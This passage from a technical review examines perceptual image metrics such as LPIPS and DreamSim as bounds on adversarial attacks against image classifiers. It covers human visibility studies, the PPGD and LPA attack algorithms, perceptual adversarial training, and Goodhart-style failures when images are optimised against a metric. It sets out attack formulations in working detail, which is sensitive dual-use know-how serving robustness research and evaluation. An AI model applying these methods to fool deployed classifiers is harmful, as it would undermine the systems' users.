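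A small study can easily find no significant difference between real and altered images because it has too few answers. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, a stricter standard that requires evidence that the average ratings of the two groups differ by less than a margin chosen in advance, here 0.2 points. All six attacks failed the test. Images altered by AdvPP, the least visible attack, averaged −0.52, while real images averaged 0.59. NCF fooled the classifier most often, on 92% of images, but its images averaged −1.69.

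Fazlija and colleagues also compared ratings of single images with 15 metrics that score an image against its original. Even for the best metrics, the rank correlation with people's ratings was rarely above 0.3, and it was close to zero for three of the six attacks. This is much weaker than the 0.94 correlation between averages. However, participants never saw the originals, so they were judging whether an image looked real, while the metrics measure its distance from the original.

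DreamSim predicts human judgments well on images that were not designed to fool it. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) studied generated images that people mistake for the original scene. A low DreamSim distance predicted that people would call the two images the same, but pixel error did not.

No study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have asked people to judge images optimised directly to raise or lower LPIPS or DreamSim. The closest evidence is still the PPGD and LPA image pairs from 2020, which were made to fool a classifier while keeping LPIPS under a limit. The claim that DreamSim and LPIPS fail on changes people can't see is therefore based on small pixel bounds, on what people noticed in other attacks of similar size, and on researchers' own inspection. This is convincing enough for DreamSim at an ℓ2 bound of 0.5, where the average change is a third of a brightness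 level. The evidence that the metrics miss changes people can see is weaker, because those images move far from the original and no pixel bound can show how different they look.

*MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that could fill the gap by generating images during the experiment. A neural network supplies the directions in which to change a photograph, and each answer from the participant determines how much the next image is changed. This measures how much change a person fails to notice along each direction, regardless of the network's own distance. With directions from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, people were less sensitive to changes in the statistics of early layers than of late ones, which Kamao and colleagues take as a sign that the early layers match human vision less well. Berardino and colleagues had found the reverse in VGG16, where the later layers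 were worse at predicting what people see. The two experiments used different networks and different summaries of their features, so they don't settle which layers a metric should use. The same method could test LPIPS or DreamSim, using directions taken from those metrics.

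## Using a perceptual metric as the limit on an attacker

An attack on an image classifier may try hundreds of altered versions of a picture, too many for people to check whether each one still looks the same. Researchers usually limit how much the pixels can change, but this rules out slight shifts and recolourings that people would barely notice. Laidlaw and colleagues instead limit the LPIPS distance from the original image. Errors in LPIPS can therefore allow obvious changes or rule out barely noticeable ones.

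### The neural perceptual threat model

The definition starts from an ideal, the true perceptual distance d*, which is how different two images look to people. Nobody can compute d*. Let ε* be the largest distance at which people cannot tell two images apart. The attacker may use any image within ε* of the original. This is narrower than the unrestricted threat model, which also allows obvious changes, such as a bright sticker in one corner, as long as people would still name the object correctly.

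The neural perceptual threat model replaces d* with an LPIPS distance. Let φ(x) be the vector of all the normalised features of image x, with each layer's features divided by the square root of its number of positions. For a classifier f and an image x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for an image x̃ such that

$$f(\tilde x)\neq y\quad\text{and}\quad \|\phi(x)-\phi(\tilde x)\|_2\le\varepsilon$$

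For most of their tests, Laidlaw and colleagues computed this unsquared, unweighted distance with AlexNet and set ε to 0.5.

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) puts such rules in a general form. A threat function assigns a number to every perturbation of an image, and a threshold on that number determines which perturbations are permitted. Robust accuracy is the probability that the classifier labels a random image correctly under every permitted perturbation. A real attack tries only some of these perturbations, so accuracy measured under attack can be higher than robust accuracy but not lower.

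Pixel norms, LPIPS and DreamSim can all serve as threat functions. The set of images permitted under a pixel norm has the same simple shape around every original image, but under LPIPS or DreamSim it is an irregular region that differs from image to image. This makes it hard for an attack to find the best step, or the way back into the region if a step leaves it.

### PPGD and LPA

Laidlaw and colleagues built two attacks for this setting. Both maximise the classifier's highest score for a wrong class minus its score for the right class. This difference is positive when the classifier makes a mistake.

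Perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD) adapts PGD. Write g for the gradient of this loss with respect to the pixels, and J for the Jacobian of φ. PPGD looks for the step δ that raises the loss most while moving the features by at most η:

$$\max_\delta\; g^\top\delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|J\delta\|_2\le\eta,\qquad \delta^*=\eta\,\frac{(J^\top J)^{-1}g}{\sqrt{g^\top (J^\top J)^{-1}g}}$$

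Suppose an image could change in only two directions. A step of length 1 moves the features by 10 in the steep direction and by 0.1 in the flat one, and the loss rises equally fast in both. An ordinary gradient step moves equally far in each direction, so it reaches the limit η on feature distance after moving about 0.1η in each. The best step moves about 0.001η in the steep direction and 10η in the flat one, which raises the loss about 50 times as much. PPGD therefore favours the directions in which LPIPS is least sensitive, which are also where LPIPS misses changes.

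The matrix JᵀJ is too large to invert, so PPGD approximates the solution with five iterations of the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of the matrix with vectors. Kettunen and colleagues found a condition number of 112 million for LPIPS. If JᵀJ is similarly ill-conditioned, five iterations stop far from the exact solution, so PPGD probably moves much less than the limit allows in directions where the distance barely changes.

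After each step, PPGD brings the image back if it has left the bound. One method moves the image down the gradient of the LPIPS distance until it is inside, which usually takes two or three small corrections. Another shrinks the perturbation, moving the image in a straight line toward the original. Against one hardened classifier on ImageNet-100, PPGD left 45.2% accuracy with the straight-line method and 28.7% with the gradient method, so testing with only the straight-line method would have overstated the classifier's robustness by 16.5 points.

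The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) lets the image leave the bound but charges for it:

$$\max_{\tilde x}\;\mathcal L(f(\tilde x),y)-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;\|\phi(\tilde x)-\phi(x)\|_2-\varepsilon\big)$$

With a bound of 0.5 and a distance of 0.6, the penalty is 0.1λ. If leaving the bound raises the loss by 1, the penalty outweighs that gain when λ is 100 but not when λ is 1. LPA starts with λ at 0.01 and runs gradient ascent. If the image ends up outside the bound, LPA multiplies λ by ten and starts another run, for five runs in all. The step size, measured in LPIPS distance, starts at ε and shrinks to a tenth of that. LPA finishes with a projection in case the image is still outside the bound.

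LPA is a stronger attack than PPGD. Against an ImageNet-100 classifier trained to resist such attacks, LPA succeeded on 98.4% of images and PPGD on 68.6%, both at a bound of 0.5.

### Perceptual adversarial training

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) trains a classifier on images that an attacker could produce inside the LPIPS bound. It chooses the classifier's parameters θ to minimise the average of the worst loss around each training image:

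$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,\tilde x)\le\varepsilon}\mathcal L_{ce}\big(f_\theta(\tilde x),y\big)\Big]$$

The inner search runs at every training step, so PAT uses a faster version of LPA that makes a single run, raises λ from 1 to 10 along the way and skips the projection. Without the projection, some training images lie outside the bound. PAT also attacks only the images that the classifier already gets right, which improves the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images.

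Laidlaw and colleagues compared PAT with ordinary adversarial training on ImageNet-100 using union accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly under each of five attacks (ℓ∞, ℓ2, JPEG, stAdv and ReColorAdv). They set the attacks to the medium strengths from their human study. PAT did not train on any of these attacks.

| Training | No attack | Union of five attacks | PPGD | LPA |
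|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 81.7% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 75.3% | 12.3% | 22.0% | 0.5% |
| PAT, bounded by the classifier itself | 72.6% | 32.5% | 29.2% | 2.4% |
| PAT, bounded by AlexNet | 75.7% | 25.5% | 31.1% | 1.6% |

PAT protects much better than ℓ2 training against attacks that neither method fully covered in training, with about the same accuracy on unaltered images. But it fails almost completely under LPA (last column), a stronger form of the attack used in its training.

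On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes, PAT's advantage is smaller. Training directly on the worst of the four test attacks at each step gave a union accuracy of 21.4%, and self-bounded PAT gave 21.9%, with similar accuracy on unaltered images. AlexNet-bounded PAT reached 27.8% but lost more than ten points of accuracy on unaltered images. PAT took only a quarter as long to train and needed no list of attacks in advance. Training on the worst attack required too much computation to run on ImageNet-100, so there is no such result for that dataset.

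PAT probably succeeds because LPIPS puts different attacks on a comparable scale. A recoloured image can be hundreds of times further from the original in ℓ2 distance than one with faint noise, and a pixel bound wide enough for both would be too wide for training to work. The two images have similar LPIPS distances from the original, so one moderate LPIPS bound covers both.

### Later tests

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 hardened CIFAR-10 classifiers, including PAT, with nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. They scored each classifier by dividing its accuracy under an attack by the accuracy of a small network trained on that attack, then multiplying by 100. A score of 50 means the classifier was half as accurate as that network.

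For the worst of the 180 attacks, PAT had the second-highest score, 3.04. Another classifier trained with the fast version of LPA scored highest, at 3.30. Because a specialist cannot be more than 100% accurate, even that classifier was right at most 3.3% of the time under its worst attack, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten classes.

The averages are less favourable to PAT. The top three classifiers, with scores between 63.5 and 67.8, were all trained against pixel-bounded attacks, two of them with additional data. They also used larger networks than a standard ResNet. Models trained on LPIPS attacks came just behind and had some of the lowest accuracies on unaltered images. The gap may be due more to data than to the threat model. Dai and colleagues used PAT with a million additional synthetic images to train a small ResNet-18, which reached 69.1, though under slightly weaker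 pixel attacks than the leaderboard uses.

Longer perceptual adversarial training (PAT) raised the average score across attack types but lowered the worst one, because the model became less resistant to elastic attacks, which warp the image. Its resistance to every other type improved. So training against LPIPS-bounded attacks generalises to unseen attacks on average, but it does not protect against all of them.

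### Goodhart's law and two sets of images

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure which tracks a goal stops tracking it once someone optimises against it. Here the goal is a limit that matches what people see, and the attacker optimises against the perceptual metric used to set that limit.

Let P be the set of altered images that people see as unchanged, and M the set that the metric's bound allows. A missed change is an image in M but not in P, and a false alarm is an image in P but not in M.

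If M contained all of P, a classifier's robust accuracy on M would be a safe minimum for its accuracy under invisible attacks. If P contained all of M, it would be a maximum. With errors of both kinds it is neither. Take 100 photographs and suppose that the attacker can fool the classifier as follows:

| Change the attacker needs | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible and inside the bound | 30 | 30 |
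| Visible but inside the bound (missed change) | 40 | 5 |
| Invisible but outside the bound (false alarm) | 20 | 45 |
| No such change exists | 10 | 20 |

A perfect search inside the bound would give a robust accuracy of 30% in case 1 and 65% in case 2. The true robust accuracy against invisible changes is 50% in case 1 and 25% in case 2, so the evaluation ranks the two classifiers in the wrong order.

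Missed changes also make an attack look stronger than it is, because some of its successes come from edits that people would notice. Some of these successes may not even be mistakes by the classifier. Muthukumar and colleagues point out that if the permitted set contains images whose true label has changed, a classifier that keeps its answer on the whole set is wrong about those images. The missed-change attack of Kettunen and colleagues pulled photographs towards quite different pictures with very little change in LPIPS. If an attack turned a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog this way, a classifier that correctly said "dog" would be counted as wrong.

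We can estimate the size of this error for LPA. At a bound of 0.5, people called 27% of its image pairs different, or about 24% after correcting for mistaken answers on identical pairs. Even if all of those were visible edits that fooled the classifier, excluding them would lower LPA's success rate only from 98.4% to about 74%. Visible edits therefore exaggerate LPA's strength but can't explain most of it. This estimate applies to LPA as Laidlaw and colleagues ran it, with no attempt to make the changes more visible.

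A perceptual metric can weaken a defence by assigning a large distance to a change people can't see. A classifier trained only on images within the metric's threshold has not been trained on invisible changes that exceed it, and a test with the same limit can't show how the classifier handles them. Such changes are easy to make. In LipSim, Ghazanfari and colleagues raised DreamSim's distance to about 0.6 with an ℓ2 change of 1.0. A test that limited attackers to a DreamSim distance of 0.25 would exclude those images, but a real attacker could still use them.

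### Why a high correlation does not help

LPIPS had a correlation of 0.94 with the visibility of seven attacks, but that correlation describes the images in the sample, and an attacker looks for images unlike them. Suppose an image can change in 1,000 directions and people see a change equally well in all of them, so that its visibility is its length. Suppose also that a metric measures 999 directions correctly but registers only a hundredth of any movement in the last one. A random perturbation has about a thousandth of its squared length in that last direction, so the metric understates its visibility by about 0.05%, and a study with random perturbations would find an almost perfect correlation. But an attacker who moves only in that direction can go 100 times as far as the metric reports.

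The same thing happens with false alarms. If the metric gave one direction ten times too much weight, random perturbations would score only about 5% too high on average, but a perturbation along that direction would score ten times too high. Adding more attacks that do not target the metric would make the estimate of the correlation more precise but would not limit either error.

### Why training on a flawed limit can still work

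PAT's results are a reasonable counterargument. Although LPIPS had both errors, training within its bound still produced classifiers that resisted unseen attacks.

This is partly because training does not need an exact limit. If the metric misses a change, the training example is harder than intended, which lowers accuracy on unaltered images somewhat. Harder examples can even improve robustness. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained on stAdv kept 53.9% accuracy under stAdv, and AlexNet-bounded PAT kept 64.5%. Laidlaw and colleagues then trained on stAdv at twice the test strength and reached 76.1%. They conjecture that PAT beat the first classifier because it trained on a wider range of changes.

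On CIFAR-10, both PAT classifiers also kept some accuracy against attacks that were, on average, outside their bounds. The test attacks had an average AlexNet distance of 1.13, slightly above the bound of 1 used for AlexNet-bounded PAT. For self-bounded PAT, the average distance was 0.88 and the bound was 0.5. However, these images were not built to be false alarms.

The case for PAT therefore depends on tests with attacks that are not limited by LPIPS. Tests with PPGD and LPA alone would not be enough, because the training and test images would then come from the same flawed set. Goodhart's law applies much more to the testing than to the training.

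### Swapping the metric

In R-LPIPS, Ghazanfari and colleagues replaced LPIPS with their adversarially trained metric inside the same two attacks. They ran the resulting attacks, R-PPGD and R-LPA, on the two PAT classifiers for CIFAR-10, with a bound of 0.5 in every case.

| Accuracy of the classifier | PPGD | R-PPGD | LPA | R-LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAT, bounded by itself | 13.1% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
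| PAT, bounded by AlexNet | 26.6% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 0.2% |

The R-LPIPS paper concludes that PAT is highly vulnerable to attacks bounded by its metric. Replacing the LPIPS bound with R-LPIPS lowers accuracy a lot under PPGD, but accuracy under LPA was already very low. More importantly, the comparison is fair only if a distance of 0.5 means the same in both metrics, and there are good reasons to think it doesn't.

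Human 2AFC judgements do not determine a metric's scale. If every R-LPIPS distance were divided by ten, the metric would rank images the same way, but a bound of 0.5 would admit images that used to be at distances up to 5. The training loss does not determine the scale either, because it passes both distances to a small network that learns to predict the human answer and can adjust to any scale.

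The R-LPIPS experiments suggest that R-LPIPS distances are on a smaller scale than LPIPS distances. When an attack that changed pixels in ImageNet-100 images by nearly 13 brightness levels targeted R-LPIPS instead of LPIPS, the R-LPIPS distances stayed far below 0.5. The R-LPIPS bound therefore seems to allow nearly every pixel change of 13 levels, and larger ones too. The two PAT classifiers kept only about 30% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when pixels could change by 8 levels, so an attack allowed these larger changes should succeed considerably more often, however well R-LPIPS matches human vision.

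The formulas add further doubt because the R-LPIPS paper mixes squared and unsquared distances and because papers apply the channel weights differently. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) scales each channel of the LPIPS features by the square root of its weight, so a weight of 0.25 multiplies the squared difference by 0.25. The same weight multiplies it by 0.0625 in the R-LPIPS formula.

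Laidlaw and colleagues had the same problem when they changed networks. AlexNet gave distances about twice as large as ResNet-50, so they halved the bound from 0.5 to 0.25 for ResNet-50. Their human study covered only ImageNet-100 photographs, so nobody has tested what an LPIPS distance of 0.5 looks like on the tiny images of CIFAR-10.

Ghazanfari and colleagues say that their altered images look unchanged, but they support this with a figure of examples and no test with observers. A fair comparison would show people images from both attacks at several bounds, pick the bounds at which people notice the change equally often, and then compare the remaining accuracy. Until someone does this, the result shows that PAT's robustness depends on the bounding metric and its scale, but not that R-LPIPS finds better invisible attacks.

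### When the defended network sets its own limit

In self-bounded PAT, the classifier being trained also supplies the features for the distance, so the set of images the attacker may use changes as the classifier learns. The classifier could therefore appear more robust because its distances have grown and fewer images fall within the limit, even if its predictions have not improved.

A self-bounded limit also restrains the attacker directly, because the classifier computes its answer from its own later features. If those features must stay close to their original values, the answer can change only a little. When a separate network sets the limit, the attacker can change the classifier's features freely as long as the other network's features barely change.

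Measured robustness can depend heavily on which network sets the limit. Laidlaw and colleagues attacked a single PAT classifier on ImageNet-100, using bounds for the two networks that they considered comparable. The classifier's accuracy under LPA was 53.8% when the classifier itself set the limit and 2.4% when AlexNet did. They use AlexNet for all their other evaluations because a self-bounded attack has a different limit for every model.

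For training, the choice of network used to measure distance matters less than the size of the bound. AlexNet-bounded PAT did better than self-bounded PAT on CIFAR-10 and worse on ImageNet-100. Its advantage on CIFAR-10 came with a wider bound. When the AlexNet bound was cut from 1 to 0.7, union accuracy fell from 27.8% to 16.7%, below the 21.9% of self-bounded training. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the reduced bound as comparable, with test attacks exceeding it by about 80% on average. Their own averages give 61%, so the reduced bound still slightly favored AlexNet.

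### Choosing a limit

Comparing classifiers requires at least a fixed external metric, and the metric's network should differ from the one under attack. An appliedAI blog post shows why, using adversarial images made to fool a VGG classifier. When the same noise patterns were added to other photographs, they rarely fooled the classifier. LPIPS with VGG gave the adversarial images clearly larger distances than the images with borrowed noise. The gap between the two sets of distances, measured by how far one distribution would have to move to match the other, was 0.181 for LPIPS with VGG and 0.005 for LPIPS with AlexNet.

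Switching LPIPS to another network does not always solve the problem. Attacks that limit how far brightness moves across the image, instead of how much each pixel changes, also shifted the AlexNet and SqueezeNet scores. appliedAI concludes that LPIPS cannot compare different kinds of attack and that human surveys are still necessary. That conclusion is a little too strong for this experiment. As the post acknowledges, noise made for one picture may be more visible on another, and in that case the LPIPS score should differ.

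Designers can also combine limits. The effect depends on whether an image has to pass all of them or only one.

| Permitted images | Missed changes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the metric's bound and a pixel bound | Fewer | More |
| Inside the bounds of several metrics at once | Fewer | More |
| Inside at least one of several bounds | More | Fewer |

A claim that an attack is invisible should be tested on images that pass every limit, because a visible edit is then accepted only if all the limits miss it. A small pixel bound is useful here because it doesn't rely on a network that can be fooled, but it also excludes the shifts and recolourings that motivated perceptual limits. A claim that a defence covers invisible changes should be tested on images that pass any one of the limits, even though some of the edits will be visible. No combination of limits can both admit fewer visible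 edits and exclude fewer invisible ones unless one of the limits improves.

Some threat models don't try to measure visibility at all. The one from Muthukumar and colleagues, called projected displacement, asks how far a perturbation moves an image towards examples of other classes. For an image x, a stored training image z of another class and a perturbation δ, it computes

$$d_{PD}(x,\delta)=\max_{z}\;\frac{2\,\max\big(0,\;\delta\cdot(z-x)\big)}{\|z-x\|_2^2}$$

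A value of 1 means that the perturbation has gone halfway to some stored image. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs with 150 ordinary corruptions, such as blur, fog and noise, a threshold on either this measure or DreamSim admitted most of the corruptions and excluded images of other classes. No threshold on the ℓ∞ distance did both. The permitted set under this measure is also convex, so an attack can project onto it exactly.

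These results are averages over ordinary corruptions, and no one optimised the perturbations against either measure. Projected displacement doesn't use a network that an attacker could fool, but by design it ignores many perturbations. With 50 stored images for each of the other 999 ImageNet classes, it checks 49,950 directions, while a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 dimensions. A perturbation confined to the unchecked dimensions, at least two thirds of the total, scores zero however visible it is. This is acceptable if the limit is only meant to preserve the image's label, but it makes the measure useless for limiting what people notice.

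### Setting the threshold with people

The threshold for any metric needs to be tested on people, in conditions similar to those where it will be used. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* reports that volunteers picked out face images with noise of up to 16/255 with 88.3% accuracy. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) treats the same bound as imperceptible, based on the majority vote of six US election security experts who looked at physical examples. The results don't necessarily conflict, because noise that is visible in a face on a screen may disappear in a physical copy. But a threshold tested in one setting is weak evidence for another, and six people are too few to estimate how often a larger group would notice the noise.

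*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a larger test of pixel bounds. In it, 330 people each saw ten photographs in five versions, one unaltered and the others with bounds of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. After seeing an example of strong noise, they judged whether each image was perturbed. The same design would work for LPIPS bounds if the images came from an attack that tries to exploit the metric, since a threshold that holds for ordinary noise may fail for images chosen because LPIPS misjudges them.

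### What recent papers do

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 use LPIPS as a measurement and limit the attacker with pixel norms. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) mentions neural perceptual threat models as an alternative but studies pixel norms. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) limits the average change per pixel value to 4/255 and also caps the change to each value. The average limit alone would let an attacker change one value in 64 by the full range. With a cap of 16/255, for example, the attacker would have to spread the same total change over at least a quarter of the values.

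Careful papers also limit what they conclude from a low score. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) treats a lower LPIPS or DISTS score as lower measured distortion, and explicitly not as evidence that people can't see the change. It also compares two attacks on the images where both succeeded, so the difference in scores can't come from the attacks succeeding on different images.

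*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compares the LPIPS distance of its attack with that of ordinary image edits. With a pixel bound of 8/255, the attacked images have a mean distance of 0.067 from the originals, compared with 0.006 for saving the same images again as high-quality JPEG files and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. The paper does not claim that the changes are invisible, and it notes that people can see some of them on close inspection. Reference points like these do not depend on the metric's scale, so they would have helped in the R-LPIPS comparison.

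Ranking attacks by a single metric can also be misleading. *DASH* (2025), which describes a framework that combines existing attacks, includes a comparison on CIFAR-10 in which an attack called Sign Flip has an LPIPS distance of 0.0025 and one called RayS has 0.0109. By LPIPS, Sign Flip is much less noticeable. But RayS scores slightly better on SSIM and much better on FID, which measures how far a whole set of images departs from the originals.

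Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, report nine quality measures because they consider none perfect. They also vary the pixel bound from 2/255 to 32/255 and compare attacks at equal success rates. Attacks that fool more classifiers look worse at a fixed bound, but they score better on almost all the measures at the same success rate, because they can reach it with a smaller bound. The quality ranking of two attacks can therefore reverse when only the way of setting the limit changes.

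## Optimising images for a metric when there is no attacker

Engineers often optimise images for a perceptual metric without wanting to fool it. For example, they may train a network to remove noise from photographs by lowering the LPIPS distance between its output and the clean original. Training follows the metric's gradient just as an attack does, so Goodhart's law can apply here too. Training doesn't limit how far the output's pixels can be from the original's, so the most likely errors are missed changes, where the output has a visible fault but a good score.

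### LPIPS as a training loss

A network that restores damaged images can be trained with a perceptual metric as its loss, the number that training tries to lower. The loss seldom reaches zero, because the damage has destroyed part of the original, so the network ends up with one of many imperfect outputs. Among errors of the same size, training favours those along the metric's flat directions, where its value changes little, even if people can easily see them. A network has less freedom than an attacker, because it uses one set of weights for every image and the flat directions vary between images. It can therefore exploit only patterns that work on many images.

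Kettunen and colleagues trained a standard restoration network of 10 million parameters to remove noise from photographs and to enlarge them fourfold, using either LPIPS or E-LPIPS as the loss. E-LPIPS gave consistently better results, both numerically and visually, but the difference was small on average. With plain LPIPS, training sometimes settled in a strange local minimum, a poor solution that small changes to the weights cannot improve. This happened only on some architectures, such as those that enlarge images with transposed convolutions, and never with E-LPIPS.

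Other architectures avoided the fault with the same loss, so LPIPS alone does not explain it. E-LPIPS differs from LPIPS in more than its random transformations; for example, it compares the colours of the two images directly. The experiment therefore shows that replacing the whole metric helped, but not which part of E-LPIPS made the difference.

Tests with human judges show that LPIPS can be a very good loss. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, trained 44 networks, one for each combination of 11 metrics and four tasks. They first trained every network on the mean absolute pixel error, then fine-tuned it on its metric. Twenty-five people compared the outputs in pairs on 20 test photographs, with the original in view. The networks tuned on LPIPS and DISTS did best at removing blur, enlarging images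 and compressing them. The mean absolute pixel error and MS-SSIM, a version of SSIM that compares images at several scales, were the best losses for removing noise.

The outputs still showed the metrics' weaknesses. Networks tuned on LPIPS and DISTS could leave noise in smooth areas, which Ding and colleagues attribute to the metrics treating noise as plausible texture. Networks tuned on GMSD, a hand-designed metric that compares edge strength, produced rather dark images, presumably because GMSD ignores local brightness. Ding and colleagues caution that such faults also depend on the architecture, the starting point and the optimiser.

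### Accuracy as a judge and value as a loss

*The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether metrics that agree better with people also make better losses. It compares six metrics that share the DISTS formula but use different encoders, one of which is an untrained VGG-16 network with random weights.

They measured each metric's accuracy by its average rank correlation with human ratings on four datasets. To measure its value as a loss, they trained SwinIR, an image restoration network, to enlarge images fourfold. Every version trained for 100,000 steps on pixel error, then for 400,000 steps on one of four losses: the metric alone, the metric with pixel error, the metric with a discriminator, or all three together. The discriminator is a second network that learns to tell SwinIR's outputs from real photographs,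 and SwinIR is rewarded for fooling it.

Four models that rate an image without seeing the original then scored the outputs from 1 to 100. The table gives the average score for two of the four losses.

| Encoder | Correlation with human ratings | Output quality, metric alone | Output quality, all three losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.853 | 59.37 | 62.09 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.810 | 54.37 | 62.53 |
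| ConvNeXt | 0.774 | 56.53 | 61.11 |
| Swin-T | 0.750 | 57.85 | 62.05 |
| CLIP | 0.701 | 42.04 | 60.79 |
| VGG-16, random weights | 0.638 | 57.99 | 57.86 |

The random network was the least accurate at measuring image similarity, but it was the second-best loss when the metric was used alone. CLIP was more accurate, but training on it produced worse images than training on pixel error alone, which scored 51.98. This may be because a similarity measure has to weigh different kinds of fault against one another, such as blur against noise, while a loss only has to fall steadily as the output approaches the original.

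Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that a metric's accuracy in judging similarity does not reliably predict how well it works as a loss, and that the link is especially weak with a discriminator. The rank correlations across the six encoders, calculated from the paper's averages, are 0.20 for the metric alone, 0.43 with pixel error, 0.31 with a discriminator and 0.89 with both. With only six encoders, the first three values are consistent with either no link or a moderate one. The 0.89 correlation doesn't fit the claim about discriminators, but the five trained encoders differ by only 1.7 points under the combined loss, so choosing a more accurate metric gains little.

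The scoring models are another weakness of the study. Earlier attacks showed that models of this kind can be fooled by changes people don't notice, and the study had no people rate the outputs. One of the four models, LIQE, gave the outputs of the Swin-T version with all three losses a higher average score (67.90) than the original photographs (67.50), even though the network had worked from copies with one sixteenth of the pixels.

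Some outputs also had checkerboard patterns, which a discriminator reduced. The study used only one restoration network, SwinIR, and one task, so the patterns may come partly from the way SwinIR builds its output. They therefore do not show that training exploited a blind spot in the metric.

### Changing the pixels directly

Optimising pixels directly rules out the restoration network as a possible cause. For each of 17 metrics, Ding and colleagues changed an image's pixels to bring it as close as possible to a reference photograph by that metric's measure, starting from random noise or a compressed copy of the photograph. The score improved substantially for every metric, but many of the final images looked worse than the starting ones.

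Metrics such as MS-SSIM and DISTS recovered the photograph. Their features are designed to differ between any two different images, so only the photograph itself has a distance of zero. Other metrics discard information, so several images can share the best score. Even with these metrics, a poor result can come from the optimiser, which may stop at a local minimum before reaching the reference.

Kettunen and colleagues used direct optimisation to find the average of several similar images. Given images n₁ to n₁₀, the average, or barycentre, under a metric d is the image x that minimises

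$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} d(x,n_i)^2$$

The image with the smallest total squared ℓ2 distance to a set of images is their pixel average. Averaging ten copies of a photograph with different random noise reduces the noise to about 32% (1/√10) of its original level, so the result looks cleaner. Averaging ten slightly shifted copies gives a blurred picture. In both cases the ten inputs look alike, but the average looks different from all of them.

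The averages under LPIPS looked even less like the inputs than the pixel averages did, although a metric that matched human vision should do better. The averages under E-LPIPS kept much of the inputs' appearance, with noise in the first case and sharp detail in the second.

The squared form of LPIPS helps to explain this. If all ten inputs are at an LPIPS distance D from one another, the average of their feature vectors is 0.45D from each. Choosing one of the inputs as x gives a sum of squared distances of 9D², while an image with the average features would give about 2D². The optimiser therefore moves away from the inputs towards the average features. Many different-looking images may come close to those features, because LPIPS has flat directions.

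These results are examples from Kettunen and colleagues, not a test with observers, and they need more systematic study. The optimisation under LPIPS also settled in a local minimum, so an average with a better score may exist. That would excuse the metric only if the better-scoring image also looked more like the inputs.

They also computed sequences of eight images leading from one picture to another, choosing the images to minimise the total squared distance between neighbours. Under ℓ2, the first picture fades into the second. Under E-LPIPS, when the two pictures were neighbouring video frames, many details moved or rotated from one position to the other. LPIPS produced some of this motion, but with poorer image quality.

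### Rebuilding a photograph from its embedding

The earlier example, in which optimising a grey image produced noise with ordinary CLIP and a recognisable picture with adversarially trained CLIP, also involved no attempt to deceive. Croce and colleagues wanted to see which images each encoder treats as similar. They added faint random noise to the grey image and ran APGD for 500 steps with an ℓ2 limit of 100. This limit allows an average change of about 66 brightness levels per value, more than enough to draw a picture.

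Both CLIP encoders reduce the image to 640 numbers, so the size of the embedding cannot explain the difference. With the adversarially trained encoder, different random starts gave versions of the same scene that were sometimes shifted slightly or mirrored, which matters little to what the picture shows.

Croce and colleagues then rebuilt 100 photographs with each encoder and used the other encoders to measure how similar the results were to the originals. The table gives the average cosine similarity, where 1 is the maximum.

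| Encoder used to rebuild the image | Scored by CLIP | Scored by robust CLIP | Scored by DINO | Scored by robust DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| CLIP, adversarially trained (robust) | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| DINO | 0.26 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| DINO, adversarially trained (robust) | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

Ordinary CLIP scored its own noise at 0.99 and the recognisable pictures at 0.70, the reverse of how people would rank them, though nobody had set out to produce that error. DINO scored the same noise at 0.07 and the recognisable pictures at 0.43, so an encoder with a different architecture and training can expose the fault. The 0.43 is harder to interpret without knowing how DINO scores unrelated photographs.

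The researchers also optimised images to match the CLIP embedding of a caption instead of a photograph. Ordinary CLIP again produced mostly noise, but it produced interpretable pictures when they optimised 32 views of the image at once, randomly altered with colour changes, shifts and cutouts. Pictures from the adversarially trained versions still had much less fine-grained noise. As with E-LPIPS, averaging over many transformations rules out many of the patterns that exploit a single view.

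### Metrics as scores in comparisons

A comparison that ranks systems by one metric favours systems trained on that metric. Ding and colleagues tested 44 networks, 11 for each task, and 43 of them scored best for their task on the metric they had been tuned on. People often disagreed with these rankings and placed the networks tuned on many of the newer metrics below those trained on pixel error alone.

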